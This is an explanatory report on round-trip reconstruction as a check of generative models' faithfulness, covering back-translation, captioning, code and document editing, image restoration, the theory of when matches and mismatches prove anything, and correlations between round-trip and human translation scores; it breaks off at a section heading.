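# Round-trip reconstruction through a second generative model as a faithfulness check

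## What a round-trip check is and how it is run

A round-trip check tests whether a generative model's output is faithful to its source material. A second model tries to reconstruct the source from the output, and a person or program compares the reconstruction with the original. Human translators call this back-translation. One translator puts an English text into Vietnamese, another translates it back into English, and an editor who reads no Vietnamese compares the two English texts. Researchers now also apply the check to picture captions, computer code and edited documents. They treat a mismatch as a sign that the first model added, lost or changed something.

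This report names six parts of the check. The *source* is what the first model, the *generator*, receives, such as a photograph, a text or a program. The generator produces the *output*, which the check examines. The *reconstructor* turns the output back into the source's form without seeing the source, and the result is the *reconstruction*. The *comparator* judges whether the source and reconstruction agree. It can be a person, a formula, a suite of software tests or another model.

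### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the source is a photograph of a dog on a sofa. The generator, a model that writes captions, wrongly adds a cat: "A dog and a cat are lying on a sofa." The reconstructor, a model that draws pictures from text, receives only this sentence and draws a dog and a cat on a sofa. The comparator then compares the drawing with the photograph. A person doing this would point to the cat. A similarity formula would return a single number, probably lower than for a caption without the cat, but the number wouldn't show what caused the drop.

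Real captioning models make this mistake. *ESREAL* (2024) reproduces captions in which LLaVA, an open model that describes images, mentions objects that aren't in the pictures, including a dining table in the background of one and several cars in another.

The redrawn picture will differ from the photograph in many other ways. The caption does not mention the dog's breed, the light or the pattern on the cushions, so the reconstructor has to fill them in. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CycleCap* that many pictures fit one text and many texts fit one picture. The comparator therefore has to ignore most of the differences and still flag the cat.

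In symbols, let x be the source, G the generator, y the output, R the reconstructor and x′ the reconstruction. The check is then:

y = G(x)

x′ = R(y)

score = sim(x, x′)

Here sim is the comparator written as a function, often on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the source and reconstruction agree in every respect that counts. Generative models give different results on different runs, so a single trip is a noisy measurement. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, therefore define the score as the mean of sim over all the trips from a source. They sample several outputs per source, usually three, and one or more reconstructions per output, usually one.

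In the formula, G and R can be the same model. Allamanis and colleagues prompted one model in two ways, first to describe a piece of code and then to write code from the description. They used a single model because, with two, poor descriptions from one would make the other look worse at coding. However, a single model brings the same tendencies to both steps. A *shared bias* is a tendency that the generator and reconstructor have in common, so that their errors coincide or cancel.

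The reconstructor must not have access to the source, either directly or through a copy inside the output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well language models edit documents by asking for an edit and then, in a separate session, for its reversal. They excluded edits that only add to the end of the document, since a model could undo those by cropping.

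The result also depends heavily on the comparator. Allamanis and colleagues list options including exact match, measures of overlap, and running the program's own tests, and they warn that a weak similarity measure may give arbitrary results. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparator for each type of document. Their recipe comparator first parses the text into ingredients, steps and tips, so that 0.2 kg of butter counts as equal to 200 g, while 800 g lowers the score sharply.

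### What a comparison can turn up

A translated instruction shows the possible outcomes more clearly than a picture does, because its faithfulness can depend on a single word. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated operator manuals for farm machinery and recorded what happened to them in translation back into English. One English sentence requires that the tractor's empty weight exceed the weight of the machine it carries or pulls. The altered Finnish version changes "must be" to "should be", which turns a safety requirement into advice. The reviewer reads only English and sees the original sentence and the back-translation.

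| Finnish translation | Back-translation into English | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| wrong: "should" | "should" | carried error |
| wrong: "should" | "must" | hidden error |
| wrong: "should" | neither word, or a broken sentence | garbled reconstruction |
| correct: "must" | "should" | false alarm |

A *carried error* is still visible in the reconstruction, so the check has worked. The reconstructor silently repairs a *hidden error*, so the reviewer sees two matching English sentences and approves a mistranslation that Finnish farmers will read. Oksanen does not count a garbled reconstruction as a detection, because a reviewer cannot tell a corrupted sentence from a mistranslated one. This rule is strict, since a cautious reviewer might send any broken sentence to someone who reads Finnish.

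A *false alarm* is a mismatch that occurs even though the output is faithful. The reconstructor may have made an error, as in the last row of the table, or the comparator may have flagged a difference that does not matter. Oksanen measured false alarms with 432 edits that do not change the meaning, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma or "Nm" with "N·m".

The comparison alone does not show which of the two steps caused a mismatch. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, had twelve bilinguals translate aircraft maintenance texts from English into Vietnamese and back. In one instruction, a test takes place in the "flight station", but in the back-translation the mechanic carries it out "while in flight". Either translator could have made the error, and only someone who read the Vietnamese could find out which. Sinaiko and Brislin noted that an incompetent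 back-translator can spoil a perfect translation, and a good back-translator can "correct" a poor translation.

Mismatches also differ in the kind of content error involved. The cat in the caption is *unsupported content*, meaning anything in the output that has no basis in the source. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) defines hallucination in captions similarly, and includes wrong counts, positions, attributes and actions as well as invented objects. An *omission* is something in the source that the output leaves out. If the caption reads only "A dog", it is true, but the reconstructor has to put the dog somewhere and may draw it on a lawn. The similarity score then falls, perhaps further than it fell for the cat. If the reconstructor instead draws a sofa, because dogs in its training pictures often lie on sofas, the check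 does not detect the omission.

A single score mixes these cases together. A comparator that lists the differences can do better. Sinaiko and Brislin, for example, sorted every discrepancy into additions, omissions, substitutions and garbled wording. Two raters who did this independently agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 for the number of errors and 0.94 for their types. The list still has to be checked against the output, because the lawn is new in the second picture and the caption never mentioned it. Whether an omission is a fault depends on the task, since a summary has to leave things out but a translation of a safety manual should not.

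### Where people use it, and why

Krestenitis and colleagues caption a photograph with one model, generate a new image from the caption with another, and use DreamSim to score how similar the two images are in appearance and content. They use the score to train the captioning model, whereas earlier researchers mostly used such scores to grade or refine captions.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translate 200 English texts through eight sequences of languages and back into English. A language model then grades each of the 1,600 results against its original.

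Allamanis and colleagues replace a stretch of code in a program with a comment containing a model's description of the missing lines. The model writes the code again from that comment, and the researchers run the project's own tests to check whether the new version works. Laban and colleagues do something similar with documents. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

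**Summaries and answers.** A reconstructor can try to reconstruct an article from its summary, or guess a question from its answer. A summary deliberately omits most of the article, so the reconstructor can't recover all of it. The comparator therefore has to look for contradictions and additions and ignore missing detail.

The check is useful in all these fields because it needs no reference answer. Grading a translation usually requires a good human translation for comparison, and grading a caption requires human-written captions. A round trip uses the source as the reference. Allamanis and colleagues could therefore go beyond the small hand-made test sets for coding models and use material from 77 open-source projects, for which nobody had written descriptions. Laban and colleagues covered 52 professional fields, from crystallography to music notation, without having experts prepare a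 correct solution for each task.

The other attraction is that the comparison is in a form the comparator can read. Oksanen gives the example of a manual in 20 languages, which may need 20 reviewers who each know both the language and the machine. Manufacturers rarely have them. With back-translation, one engineer who reads English could review all 20 versions. The same advantage applies to automatic judges. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that a judge that only has to compare two English paragraphs need not be stronger than the models under test, which is useful when those models are already the best available.

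Back-translation has long appealed to people partly because it is cheap, but its reliability has also long been doubted. Sinaiko and Brislin compared it with two other ways of testing a translation: asking readers questions about the text, and having mechanics follow it to adjust part of a helicopter engine. They ranked back-translation as the least expensive method but also the one deserving the least confidence, and advised always using other techniques alongside it.

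### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists who ran surveys in several countries needed the same questionnaire in languages they could not read, and back-translation gave them some control over the result. Others had used the method before, but *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made it widely known. The psychologist Richard Brislin had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, with ten languages among them, translate or back-translate six essays to learn what makes a translation good and how to show that two versions are equivalent.

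*Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013), a thesis that argues against the method, examines Brislin's article in detail. One bilingual translates the text, and another translates it back without having read the original. If the two versions in the original language are identical, this suggests that the translation between them is equivalent. Brislin stressed the word "suggest" and gave several reasons why the translation might not be equivalent. Both translators may habitually pair "amigo" with "friend", although the words do not mean quite the same thing, which is the simplest form of shared bias. The back-translator may make sense of a bad translation and so hide its errors. Or the translation may keep so much of the source language's grammar that it is easy to reverse but useless to anyone who speaks only the target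 language.

Machine translation researchers adopted the term "back-translation" for a way of creating training data that involves no comparison with an original. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) describes how to train an English-to-German system on German text that has no English counterpart. A second system translates the German into English, and the first trains on the resulting pairs of machine-made English and genuine German. On a standard English–German test, this raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 2.8 to 3.7 points.

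Two years later, the comparison itself became a training signal in work on images. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to turn horses into zebras or photographs into imitations of Monet without matched pairs. A network trained only to produce convincing zebras could match any horse picture with any zebra picture. CycleGAN therefore trains two networks together, one for each direction, and penalizes every difference between the original picture and the one that comes back. A network can also reduce this penalty by hiding information about the original in the zebra picture. The paper's name for the property, *cycle consistency*, is now the usual term in work on images.

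Round-trip checks also have roots in software testing. Programmers have long tested compression software by checking that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the same file, and Allamanis and colleagues cite this kind of test as their model. But captioning models and translators lack the exact inverse that a compression program has, so a match proves nothing unless extra conditions hold.

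### The direct check

The alternative is a *direct check*, which compares the output with the source without a reconstruction. For captions of aerial photographs, *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* describes a small model that receives the image and caption and lists the words the image does not support, with a probability for each. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) applies the same approach to summaries. A language model receives the article and the summary and has to quote the first part of the summary that the article does not support.

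Oksanen compared the two methods, using the same small language model as the starting point for both. For the round trip, the model translates each manual back into English. For the direct check, it receives the English sentence and its translation, and answers either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by the difference. For the tractor's weight, the direct checker should report that the Finnish has "should" where the English has "must".

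A direct check omits the reconstruction step, so no reconstructor can repair an error or introduce a new one. But it needs a comparator that can handle both forms, such as Finnish and English, or pixels and words. People have often used the round trip because they had no such comparator or did not trust the one they had. The round trip gives a reviewer more to look at, since it produces a whole English sentence instead of a verdict. But a reviewer who knows no Finnish cannot confirm that the sentence matches the Finnish, and so depends on a model's interpretation of the Finnish under either method.

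## What a match or a mismatch proves in theory

A round-trip check judges an output only by its reconstruction, so it works only if errors in the output remain visible in the reconstruction. Laban and colleagues call this requirement *error faithfulness* and divide it into two conditions: the reconstructor must be approximately *injective*, meaning that different outputs lead to different reconstructions, and its own errors must not cancel the generator's.

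### How each condition fails

The Finnish tractor manual shows how the check can fail when the reconstructor is not injective. If the reconstructor translates both the correct word and the wrong word as "must", the two Finnish versions produce the same English sentence, and no comparator can tell them apart.

Cancellation works differently. In an invented example, a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros. The correct rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar, but the model uses 0.80, so a payment of $100 becomes €80. The reconstructor converts it back at the same wrong rate and gets $100. The reconstructed ledger matches the original to the cent, although every euro amount is wrong. The reconstructor is injective, since different euro amounts always give different dollar amounts, but its own error happens to undo the generator's.

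The two faults need different tests. Testing the currency converter with a correct ledger reveals its fault at once, because €90 comes back as $112.50. The Finnish reconstructor translates correct sentences correctly, so only a deliberately wrong sentence reveals its fault.

Laban and colleagues think errors are unlikely to cancel out over a round trip. They argue that language models are partly random, so the chance that the return step exactly reverses an earlier error should be negligible. This is convincing for random slips, such as a dropped row, but less so for a mistaken belief about an exchange rate, which the same model would probably apply in both directions. Laban and colleagues also inspected low-scoring documents by hand and consistently found real loss or corruption. This supports trusting a low score, but the inspection could not have found hidden errors, because those produce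 high scores.

A high score can also come from an output that was easy to reverse. A model that returns the document unchanged scores perfectly, and one that makes only half of the requested edit has less to undo. Laban and colleagues found such partial edits in about one step in six and concluded that their scores might slightly overstate what the models can do. They interpret the score as a measure of how well content survives a cycle of edits, not of how well the model made any single edit.

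### A bound on the error

In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) turns these conditions into an inequality for physical simulation, where a single neural network can step a fluid or plasma forward or backward in time. Scheinker runs the network forward some number of steps, then back the same number, and measures how far the result is from the starting state.

For a single step, and in the notation used above, let y* be the correct output. The inequality then becomes:

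(‖x − x′‖ − δ) / L ≤ ‖y − y*‖ ≤ (‖x − x′‖ + δ) / μ

The double bars stand for distance. The middle term is the true error in the output, and ‖x − x′‖ is the mismatch that the comparator measures. The number δ is the mismatch that remains when the reconstructor receives the correct output. If two outputs are a distance d apart, their reconstructions are at least μd and at most Ld apart.

The right-hand side limits how large the error can be despite a match. If the reconstructor gives two different outputs the same reconstruction, μ is zero and there is no limit. In the ledger example, μ is 1.25, because every euro becomes $1.25, and δ is $12.50. The mismatch is zero, so the error can be at most 12.50 / 1.25 = €10, which equals the actual error.

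A mismatch proves that the output is wrong only if the mismatch is larger than δ, the most that the reconstructor could cause by itself. *Bidirectional Autoregressive Latent Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Magnetohydrodynamics* (2026), an earlier paper on the same method, makes the weaker claim that any mismatch proves an error entered somewhere on the round trip. The reconstructor could have introduced that error.

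The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, because μ applies at every step. With a μ of 0.9, twenty steps can shrink a difference to as little as 12% of its original size.

In tests on 50 simulations of a magnetized fluid that the network had not trained on, ranking the runs by mismatch gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true error, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Errors from the two halves of the round trip rarely cancelled, even though one network did both. For simulations of a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas, the correlation was only 0.11. Scheinker explains that those runs differed too little in difficulty for the differences to stand out from measurement noise.

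The check also caught a case that repeated sampling missed. Scheinker gave the network a vortex unlike anything in its training data. After five steps, the vortex had a larger round-trip mismatch than any of the 50 ordinary runs. But when the network simulated it several times with different random seeds, the results agreed more closely than for any ordinary run, which would have made it look like the most reliable case.

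Scheinker expects language to differ, with μ close to zero, because so many different texts lead back to the same one. Estimating δ and μ also requires outputs already known to be right or wrong. For text, planted errors like Oksanen's can serve this purpose.

### Tasks that discard detail and tasks that invent it

The same round-trip check can miss additions in one task and constantly raise false alarms in another, depending on how the second model handles detail when it reconstructs the original.

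Suppose a model draws a picture from the sentence "A dog is lying on a sofa" and adds a lamp in the background. To check the picture, a second model writes a caption for it. Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the second model may well write "A dog is lying on a sofa". The two sentences would then match even though the first model added a lamp. In terms of the inequality, μ is close to zero for anything a caption would normally leave out.

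When the caption is the output, the reconstructor has to invent whatever the caption leaves out. This makes δ large even for a perfect caption, and a small error can go unnoticed among the differences. A cat that the caption wrongly adds is easier to detect in this direction, because the reconstructor will probably draw it.

Translation falls between the two. Someone translating back into English rarely has to invent a whole scene, but may have to choose a pronoun, a tense or a degree of politeness that the other language leaves open.

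Laban and colleagues chose their tasks to avoid both problems as far as they could. They excluded instructions such as making a recipe more appealing, because many results would be acceptable and no instruction could specify a unique way back. Sorting a document's sections destroys their original order, so they had the model record that order in a separate file so that the reconstructor wouldn't have to guess. These rules make the scores easier to interpret but limit the method to precisely reversible tasks.

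### Image restoration and the limits of any check

Image restoration is a clear test of reconstruction that discards detail, because the reconstructor follows known physics and adds no errors of its own. A generative model takes a coarse brain image from a scanner with a weak magnet (the source) and produces a sharp image (the output). A program then reconstructs the source by blurring and shrinking the sharp image as the weak scanner would have. If the result differs from the coarse scan, the sharp image must contain an error.

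In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) deliberately generated false brain structures to study them. They degraded 1,450 high-quality scan slices to imitate a weak scanner, then had a diffusion model restore them while steering it toward false detail in chosen patches. Half of the false details contradict the degraded scan. The other half are consistent with it, so they practically vanish when a program degrades the restored image again.

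Within the patches, the squared error after degradation was 0.006 for ordinary restorations without planted details, 0.039 for contradictory details, and 0.003 for consistent details. The sharp images with consistent details were almost twice as far from the truth as the ordinary restorations, but a round-trip score would have rated them as more faithful because their error after degradation was lower.

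Kim and colleagues then trained a neural network to detect false details directly from the sharp image and the coarse scan together. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random image with a false detail above a random image without one. The detector reached 0.91 for contradictory details and 0.77 for consistent ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It probably beat guessing on consistent details because it had learned what false brain tissue tends to look like, since the coarse scan could hardly have helped. On real restorations produced by other models and labeled by people, the AUC was 0.73.

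*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. An *inverse problem* is the task of working out what produced a measurement. The paper calls a restoration consistent if degrading it gives back the measurement to within the noise. This amounts to passing a round-trip check in which physics, rather than a second model, reconstructs the measurement.

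Suppose the noise never exceeds ε, and a consistent restoration contains a false detail. After degradation, the true image and the restoration both lie within ε of the measurement, so they lie within 2ε of each other. Degradation must therefore almost erase the false detail. A detail that meets this condition can pass the check even if it is large in the restoration.

How large false details can get depends on how many realistic images fit the measurement. Iagaru and colleagues call these images the *feasible set*, and its diameter is the distance between the two that differ most. No false detail in a consistent, realistic restoration can be larger than this diameter. But any method that always gives nearly the same answer for a measurement, however good it is, will produce false details of up to half the diameter for some true images.

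A match doesn't prove that a reconstruction is correct, because different inputs can produce the same measurement. For example, if a camera records only the average of two neighboring pixels, a reading of 50 could come from 0 and 100, 100 and 0, or 50 and 50. A program that always answers "0 and 100" for this reading passes the check even when the true pixels are 100 and 0 and its answer is badly wrong. A better program can't tell which pair is correct from the average alone. Someone has to take another measurement, or the program has to report all the possibilities instead of one.

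The proofs assume that the mapping from output back to input is fixed and known, so they don't apply directly to language models. But the argument behind them depends only on two different outputs leading to the same reconstruction. Suppose a model expands a doctor's brief notes into a letter and adds that the patient has no allergies. A second model condenses the letter into notes and omits that sentence as routine. The new notes match the originals even though the letter contains a statement the doctor never made.

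### Keeping information without telling the truth

A match shows that the output held enough information for this reconstructor to rebuild the source, but not that the output is true as other readers would understand it.

Suppose a captioning model always writes "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and a drawing model swaps the two words in the same way. The first model captions a photograph of a dog "A cat is lying on a sofa", and the second turns that caption into a picture of a dog. The pair scores perfectly on every photograph because the models share a code, even though every caption about a cat or dog is false. The score would be the same if both models used "blue" or a string of digits for dogs.

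Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove this for CycleGAN, the pair of image networks that learn from a penalty on round-trip differences. Let s be a swap, such as exchanging dogs and cats, and let s⁻¹ undo it. Take a generator and a reconstructor that work perfectly, so that R(G(x)) = x. Now add the swap before the generator, and undo it after the reconstructor:

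s⁻¹(R(G(s(x)))) = s⁻¹(s(x)) = x

If the first model swaps two animals and the second swaps them back, the round trip is still perfect, but the first model's output describes the wrong animal. CycleGAN also tests whether the outputs as a group look like genuine examples. If the swapped items are equally common, the group looks the same as before and this test passes too. The round-trip penalty that Zhu and colleagues introduced rules out mappings that lose information, so it doesn't catch a one-to-one swap, which loses none.

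Moriakov and colleagues also showed that networks can learn such shuffles. They trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the obvious solution is to change nothing. The networks instead learned to swap digits, for example turning a 2 into a 6 and then back into a 2. In another experiment, CycleGAN translated one type of brain scan into another. Mirroring its results left to right raised its overall loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, but agreement with the true scans fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels.

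Consistent errors are harder to catch than scattered ones. *CVT-Bench* (2026), a test of how models keep track of objects when the viewpoint changes, also checks whether a set of statements about positions can all be true of one scene. Randomly reversing 1% of the statements left 36% of the synthetic scenes possible, and reversing 10% left almost none. But reversing every statement can produce a mirror image of the real scene, which is also possible.

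Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the same weakness when they asked pairs of language models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger or smaller than 72. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself, so the researchers can count the error without knowing the right answer. But this check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, and the rest were consistent errors.

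The extreme case is a reconstructor built as the exact mathematical inverse of the generator. Scheinker points out that the check then measures nothing, because the inverse undoes whatever the generator did, right or wrong. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) runs into this problem because it models changes in the shape of Chinese characters as a flow that can run forward or backward in time. Running the same flow both ways returns to the start by construction, so a match cannot show that an ancient character and a later one correspond. To verify a candidate pair, the method instead runs the later character backward through the flow and compares the result with the observed ancient character.

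Checking with something from outside the pair also helps against private codes. A separately trained drawing model would draw a cat when given the word "cat", which would expose the swap. But separate training doesn't remove mistakes common to both models' data. For example, Brislin's two translators didn't need a secret agreement to pair "amigo" with "friend".

### What a passed output is worth

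Users of a check mostly want to know what fraction of the outputs that pass are still wrong. This depends on what fraction were wrong before the check, how many of those the reconstructor exposes, and how often it flags a correct output.

In this invented example, a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error. The check wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the 900 faithful outputs and passes the other 720. The two columns show a reconstructor that exposes 85% of the errors and one that exposes 30%.

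| | 85% exposed | 30% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the check flags | 85 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 15 | 70 |
| All outputs that pass | 735 | 790 |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 2.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 32% | 14% |

With the better reconstructor, a pass is useful evidence because it lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 2%. With the weaker one, a pass lowers that chance only to 8.9%, even though the check produced 210 flags. If the reconstructor exposed only 20% of errors, the same as the false-alarm rate, 10% of the passed outputs would be wrong, and the check would be no better than setting outputs aside at random.

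A user therefore learns very little from the share of matches. It is 73.5% in one column and 79% in the other, and the higher figure belongs to the worse check. A user who doesn't know the exposure rate might even prefer the worse check.

Flags are also less likely to be correct as generators improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the better reconstructor would flag about 8 or 9 of them along with 198 faithful ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 24 of every 25 flagged outputs may stop looking carefully.

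### Why a second reconstructor may add little

An obvious remedy is to add a second reconstructor and pass an output only if both reconstructions match the source. Its value depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for two models that judge the same claims, and it applies equally to two reconstructors. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is:

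m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the reconstructors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reconstructors miss exactly the same errors.

If two reconstructors each miss 15% of errors and their misses are independent, only about 2 of 100 wrong outputs get past both. Using classifiers that read the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, about 7 and 6 of the 100 wrong outputs, respectively, would get past both reconstructors. At a correlation of 1, the second reconstructor would miss the same 15 as the first and add nothing.

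Adding a second reconstructor also increases the number of false alarms, because either reconstructor can now raise one. If the false alarms are independent, their number rises from 180 to 324.

The two reconstructors' errors are likely to be correlated when both share a bias with the generator. If all three models tend to write "must" in safety manuals, both reconstructors will change the same "should" to "must". Running one reconstructor again with a different random seed helps even less. On one fluid benchmark, Scheinker found that results from different seeds differed from each other about one-fourteenth as much as they differed from the truth.

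Choosing a model from another family made little difference in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, although it is common advice. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models' individual accuracy mattered more. It also matters more in the ledger of 100 errors, where two independent reconstructors that each expose 30% would together miss 49 errors, while a single one that exposes 85% would miss 15.

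However, better models may be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. This correlation could offset some of the benefit of switching to two stronger reconstructors.

A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

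## Translation: comparing round-trip scores with human ratings

Researchers have argued for decades about whether round-trip scores are related to translation quality. They usually test this by scoring a set of translation systems by round trip and checking whether people also prefer the higher-scoring systems. They rarely count the errors that a back-translation exposes, because someone who reads both languages would first have to mark the errors in the translations.

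### What a correlation over systems measures

Each system translates the same test sentences, a back-translator translates the outputs back into the original language, and the researchers average sim(x, x′) over the sentences for each system. They then compare these averages with a measure that doesn't depend on the back-translation. Human ratings are the best choice. A cheaper option is a *reference-based score*, which compares the output with a human translation of the same text. BLEU, for many years the usual score of this kind, counts the short runs of words that the output shares with the human translation.

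The comparison gives a correlation from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's is the share of system pairs that are in the same order under both measures, minus the share in opposite orders.

Round-trip scores can correlate perfectly with human ratings across systems even if the check misses most errors. In the table below, three invented systems each translate 100 sentences. Back-translation correctly flags 30% of the wrong translations and mistakenly flags 20% of the correct ones.

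| System | Wrong translations | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 14 | 23 |

The number of flags rises linearly with the number of errors, so the correlation is 1, and anyone using the flags to choose between the systems would choose correctly. But the check passes 42 of the 60 wrong translations, and 18 of system A's 21 flags are false alarms. The ranking is correct whenever the check flags wrong translations at a higher rate than correct ones and both rates are the same for every system, so a correct ranking doesn't show how high those rates are.

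*System-level* validity is enough for a company that wants to buy the best translation system, because it needs only the ranking. An engineer who has to approve one sentence in a tractor manual needs to know how often a wrong sentence passes, which is a question of *sentence-level* validity.

### Word overlap and paraphrase

In *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005), Harold Somers advised against using round trips to evaluate translation systems. Menno van Zaanen and Simon Zwarts reached the same conclusion a year later. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020), Moon, Cho and Park trace the advice largely to the finding that the BLEU score between the source and its back-translation correlated poorly with the BLEU score between the system's output and a human translation.

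Somers also had an objection that doesn't depend on BLEU. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) summarizes it as the problem that a round trip can both hide errors and raise false alarms, much as Sinaiko and Brislin had put it in 1973. A better similarity score can't detect an error that the back-translator has already repaired.

The poor correlation depended on the score. In 2010, Milam Aiken and Mina Park had people rate both the one-way translations and the round trips, and the two sets of ratings correlated positively. Moon and colleagues concluded that the round trip needed a score that recognizes paraphrase. In one of their examples, an English sentence about students' behavior came back from German with "immediately" for "instantly" and "will not" for "won't". BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th of 1,997. SBERT and BERTScore, which use a language model's numerical representation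 of meaning, ranked it near the middle.

The same example contains a difference that comparing the English texts could not reveal. The system wrote "Schüler" (school pupils), while the human translator wrote "Studenten" (university students), and both can be translated back into English as "student". The source doesn't make clear which is right, but if it had been about a university, "Schüler" would have been wrong and the back-translation would have looked just as good.

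Moon and colleagues tested the new comparators on systems from a 2019 translation competition, where people had rated the translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 22 English-to-German systems, they repeated the experiment with eight back-translators of different quality:

- With BLEU as the comparator, Pearson correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.51 with the weakest back-translator to 0.85 with Microsoft's online system.
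- With SBERT, they stayed between 0.91 and 0.95.
- With BERTScore, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

A poor back-translator therefore did little harm to the ranking as long as the comparator did not heavily penalize rewording. Results varied much more across languages. For translation out of English into eight languages, the average correlation rose from 0.22 with BLEU to 0.65 with BERTScore, but the BERTScore correlations ranged from 0.07 for Chinese to 0.97 for Kazakh. Even so, the round trip with BERTScore had a higher average than YiSi-2, a direct check from the same competition, which averaged 0.44.

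The back-translator's training data may matter as well as its quality. Microsoft's system and one from Facebook had almost the same BLEU score, but round trips through Microsoft's agreed slightly better with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.96 against 0.93 with BERTScore). Facebook's had trained on the competition's data. Moon and colleagues suggest that such back-translators may restore what a faulty translation has lost, so that good and bad systems get similar scores. In their example, a translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the back-translator restores the full name. They didn't count how often such repairs happened.

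### Systems that copied words they could not translate

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, found another cause of the early failures. The statistical systems of the 2000s built translations from phrases in their training data and, by default, copied unknown words unchanged. In one example, a system leaves the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech" in its German output. The round trip then reproduces both words perfectly, even though the system failed to translate them. A better system translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which comes back as "Biotechnology" and scores lower because it doesn't match the original word.

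Copying source words into the translation breaks the rule that the reconstructor must not receive a copy of the source inside the output. It also breaks the condition that made the invented ranking above correct. When a system copies more words, the check misses a larger share of its errors, so the worst systems can get the best scores.

To test the explanation, Zhuo and colleagues trained statistical systems for six translation directions between English and German, Czech or French. They ran each system twice, once copying unknown words and once dropping them. The Pearson correlations between round-trip and reference-based BLEU were between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they dropped them.

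Such a complete reversal is strong evidence that copying mattered, but the correlations near 1 exaggerate how well round-trip scores rank systems. For German to English without copying, Pearson's correlation between the two scores was 1.00 but Kendall's was only 0.20, so the scores ordered 60% of the pairs of systems alike and 40% differently. This can happen when one or two systems are far worse than the rest, because they largely determine Pearson's correlation even if the order of the others is close to chance. Both scores were BLEU scores, so this experiment involved no human ratings.

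Neural translation systems copy less from the source than statistical systems do. Zhuo and colleagues found that about 9% of the words in a neural German–English translation matched words in its source, compared with 17% to 21% for the statistical systems. Most of the neural matches were names that are the same in both languages.

They then tried to predict the reference-based scores of five systems in each of ten translation directions from round trips alone. The predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.58 with the actual scores when the round trip began with the step under test, as in a faithfulness check, and 0.86 when it began in the other language, so that the step under test came last. This is probably because the comparator evaluates only the last step's output. In a faithfulness check, that output comes from the reconstructor, so the score may depend more on the reconstructor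 than on the generator.

Zhuo and colleagues also guard against copying by pairing every translation system with every competitor's back-translator and averaging the scores, instead of having each system translate its own output back. When they added two copying systems to groups of three to five ordinary ones, the usual method's correlations with the reference-based scores were between −0.30 and −0.40, while the cross-system method's were between 0.92 and 0.98. The cross-system method works because the back-translators handle copied words differently, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all of them repair.

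### One sentence at a time

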